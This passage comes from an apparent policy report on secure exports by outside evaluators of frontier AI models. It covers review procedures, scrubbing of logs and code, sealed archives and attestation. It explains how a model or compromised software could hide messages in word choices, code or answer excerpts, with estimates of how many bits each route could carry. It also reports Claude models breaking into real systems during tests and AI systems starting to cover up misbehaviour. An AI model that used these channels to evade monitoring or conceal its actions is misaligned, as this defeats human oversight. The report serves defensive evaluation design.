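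6. Staff record the decision, check the signatures and copy the file to a new disc.

The second reviewer should preferably come from outside the company, such as from a government institute, because two employees would share an interest in how the results look. Either reviewer can refuse a passage, but only for a reason on the agreed list. The evaluator keeps the right, as METR did, to tell the public that something is missing and whether her conclusions depend on it.

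The reviewers also need to know who will receive the files. Brännvall and colleagues distinguish between a release to a known recipient with comparable controls and one that anybody might obtain, which calls for a stricter test. An evaluator's office seems to be a known recipient, but attackers may target it. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near misses. The reviewers in this example therefore apply the stricter test to every file, as if the evaluator were going to publish it.

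| Requested | What leaves | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of notes | The notes in plain text, with a few cuts | 30 KB |
| Table of 50 scores | Whole numbers on a fixed form | 1 KB |
| 2,000 lines of code | Source code, in a standard layout | 80 KB |
| 50 GB of logs | A summary and 20 short excerpts | 70 KB |

The total is about 181 KB, less than 4% of the allowance.

#### Notes

The notes are about 5,000 words long, so each reviewer can read them in 25 minutes. The developer's expert might strike out the name of an unannounced project and a sentence revealing that training improved after the company changed the order of its data. Most of what the evaluator wants to report, such as that the model ignored an instruction in 12 tests, can stay.

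The evaluator should write the notes herself. If she let an AI model inside the network draft them, the model could hide a message in its choice of words. Even one free choice between two synonyms in every ten words would let it hide 500 bits in 5,000 words of notes, nearly enough for two 256-bit cryptographic keys.

#### Scores

The table of scores is the easiest item to approve because the reviewers have already agreed on its form. A trusted computer rounds the scores to whole numbers and puts them in the agreed order. The reviewers then compare the table with earlier releases, because the trend across successive models may be secret too.

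The parties should agree on how to round scores before anyone knows the results. Otherwise the developer could choose whichever rounding sounded better, such as "below 2" for 1.97. If an exact score is secret, the form can instead state only whether the model passed a threshold that the parties chose in advance.

#### Code

The evaluator can take out source code that people have read, but no compiled programs. The review can be much shorter if she brought most of the code in with her. Suppose she wants to take out 2,000 lines, and staff kept a signed copy of 1,700 of them when she arrived. If a comparison shows that those lines haven't changed, the reviewers need to read only the 300 new ones. At 200 lines an hour, that takes each of them an hour and a half instead of ten hours.

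Some of the new lines probably call the developer's internal software. The evaluator replaces those calls with placeholders, so outsiders can follow her method but would have to write their own replacements to run it. A trusted program standardises the spacing and removes comments, because both are easy places to hide data. If the model under test wrote any of the code, she can rewrite it or leave it behind, because the names and order of its instructions could also carry a message.

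#### Logs

The logs are 10,000 times the size of the whole allowance. They are two-fifths as large as the compressed weights, so the reviewers couldn't rule out that the logs contained a large part of the model. If the logs were all ordinary text, they would hold about 8 billion words, which would take one person about 460 years to read at six hours a day, 250 days a year.

The evaluator therefore analyses the logs inside the isolated environment and takes out only a page or two of counts and 20 excerpts of about 500 words each. The excerpts total about 10,000 words, which each reviewer can read in about 50 minutes.

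Choosing the excerpts is harder than reading them, because either side could skew the selection. An evaluator who picked all 20 might show only the model's worst moments, and a developer might leave those out. The two could agree to let the evaluator pick ten, draw the other ten at random, and label each excerpt with how it was chosen. The random draw also makes it harder for compromised software to send a message out through the logs, since the software can't predict which passages will be released.

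#### The disc and the record

The evaluator's notes, code and logs would fit many times over on a 700 MB write-once disc, which is far too small for the compressed model weights. Staff should still write the disc on a trusted computer, because the disc's unused space could hold a huge number of smaller secrets.

Brännvall and colleagues describe a system that releases each approved output with its audit log and returns rejected outputs for revision. For an isolated training environment, a complete log could itself reveal secrets, for example by naming a refused file. The full log stays inside, so a shorter one leaves with the disc. The shorter log gives the size of each file, the names of the reviewers, the number of refusals and the general reason for each refusal.

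### The conflict over reasoning text

The draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers cross the inner border out of a Weight Enclave. An evaluator working elsewhere in the SL5 Network would then never see that reasoning.

Evaluators have good reason to want an AI agent's raw reasoning text. A log of actions can show what the agent did, but the same action may come from a mistake or an attempt to deceive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot on the risks from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR had access to raw reasoning text in that pilot, which it ran with the four companies.

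Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the problem with four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The commands alone can establish that a break-in happened, but they are poor evidence of whether the model thought the target was real. A model that realised the target was real and carried on would be much more worrying than one that didn't. The model's written reasoning may settle this, though models don't always write down what drives their choices.

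Bandwidth is a weak reason for withholding reasoning from evaluators. Suppose an evaluator needs 10,000 transcripts, each with 500 tokens of answer and 9,500 of reasoning. Together they come to 100 million tokens, or about 208 MB uncompressed. Sending them across the inner border would use a third of a 625 MB daily cap. A company might need to strip the reasoning from its everyday traffic, but it could make an exception for an evaluation.

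Secrecy is a better reason to restrict reasoning text, and it applies mostly at the outer border of the SL5 Network. Reasoning text can show a rival how a model reaches its answers, which makes it valuable for training an imitation. It also gives a compromised program ten times as much text to hide data in as 1,000-token transcripts would. It seems sensible to let the full reasoning out of the enclave for evaluators to study, but to let only short excerpts leave the SL5 Network.

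### Analysis inside, sealed archives and attestation

That leaves the public without most of the evidence. An evaluator can partly make up for this by analysing everything inside the environment, by preserving the evidence for a later inspector, or by having trusted people read it and vouch for what they saw.

Analysis inside the environment works well for questions with short answers. If the evaluator reports that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 37 of 2,000 runs, for example, only two numbers have to leave. But the answer's reliability depends on how complete the collection of logs is. Anthropic first looked for break-ins like those above in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered that set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR.

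Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The company found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Nobody could have exported and read that many transcripts, so the work had to happen inside. An evaluator should be able to search the logs she receives and ask where they come from and what is missing. She should also bring her own search tools, because one Claude model may overlook the same things as another.

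She could run those tools much more easily in the wider SL5 Network than in a Weight Enclave, where only tested and signed code may run. That is another reason to move the reasoning text out of the enclave.

#### How a sealed archive works

A sealed archive preserves evidence that can't leave yet. When the evaluation ends, staff copy the logs, the full reasoning and the evaluator's working files to storage that nobody can overwrite. A trusted computer then calculates a hash, a fingerprint of the archive's exact contents. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes long, so the evaluator can print it on paper and take it out.

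Years later, an inspector can recalculate the hash inside the network and compare it with the printed one. Altering even one word of the archive would almost certainly change the hash, so a match is strong evidence that nobody has tampered with it. The developer and the evaluator can each hold one of two keys, so that neither can open the archive alone. A third party can keep a second copy in another protected building in case the first disappears.

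If suspect software calculates a file's hash, it could substitute 32 bytes of its own choosing, enough for a cryptographic key. An outsider could also guess the contents of a short file, such as a table of scores, and test each guess against the hash. Staff can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeping that number inside the isolated environment.

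A matching hash doesn't prove that the archive was complete when staff sealed it. An archive built from Anthropic's first search would have lacked the transcripts that the search missed. An AI model might also remove evidence. An October 2026 entry in METR's list of updates warns that AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour, and recommends treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical. The archive should therefore include logs from equipment that the tested model can't alter.

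#### What a reviewer can vouch for

Attestation is already in use. METR (2025) examined non-public evidence behind an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the next report unredacted, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

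METR hasn't always confirmed that a company's omissions were justified. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) marked the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It also said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviewers with access to confidential material can evidently still disagree with the company. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

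The main objection is that readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgements. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so a reviewer can't check figures against an accepted rule, as a financial auditor often can. METR conceded that the redactions in its November assessment left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team wasn't unanimous about the speed-up.

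A reviewer's attestation seems strongest for narrow facts, such as whether a quotation is accurate, whether a redacted passage contains only technical details, or whether the evaluator left out a contrary result. It is weaker for a broad claim that a model is safe, because another expert might read the same evidence differently. Two teams could reduce this problem by judging the evidence separately and publishing both verdicts.

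A sealed archive would also make attestation more credible, because the evaluator and the developer would both have more reason to be careful if they knew an inspector might open it in three years. But the public would still have to wait, and the model might be obsolete by then.

### How the design fares against each threat

The design works best against carelessness, such as a forgotten comment or project name, which has to get past a conversion to plain text and two readers. It is more likely to miss text whose meaning reveals something sensitive, especially when facts that are harmless on their own leave in separate exports. Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and each could release something that becomes revealing when read alongside another's report. One office at the developer should therefore keep a list of everything that any evaluator has taken out.

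A dishonest insider couldn't take the weights this way, because the compressed copy is almost 700,000 times larger than the approved files. She could still take a small secret. For example, an evaluator might describe a confidential training method as an observation about the model's behaviour, and the developer's expert might not recognise it. An employee who added something after approval would invalidate the signatures. If both reviewers were dishonest, they could approve almost anything up to 5 MB.

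Compromised software has few places to hide data, because a person writes the notes and trusted programs round the scores and standardise the code. The main weakness is the excerpts from the model's answers, which must keep its exact words. If the software could still hide 0.1 bits per token despite the answers being recomputed, the excerpts' 13,000 or so tokens could carry about 1,300 bits, enough for five cryptographic keys. The model itself may also have learned to hide data in its answers.

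A stolen key to one of the encrypted drives that carry large transfers between enclaves could be more dangerous than a stolen password, which is of little use to an outsider who can't connect to the isolated network. The draft requires AI chips to keep their keys in protected hardware, and the drive keys need similar protection.

The developer can misuse the procedure too, by calling an unwelcome finding secret or by taking months to review it. The agreed list of secrets and the outside reviewer make this harder, and a deadline would help limit delays. But a developer that controls the building can always end the evaluator's access, leaving her with only the files already released and what she remembers.

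Equipment at the border can inspect every export except what people remember. An evaluator couldn't memorise a model's weights, but she might learn in an afternoon which training method had worked after a year of failed experiments, and explain it to a rival in two sentences. The draft relies on vetting and signed agreements, which range from ordinary confidentiality promises to restrictions on what the most trusted staff may do after they leave. The agreements may deter her, and they give the company grounds to sue, but they can't show that she has told anyone.

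A developer could reduce this risk by showing evaluators less, for example by letting them see test results but not training methods, or by limiting each person to one part of the work. But that would undermine the purpose of employee-like access, which is to let evaluators notice problems they didn't know to ask about.
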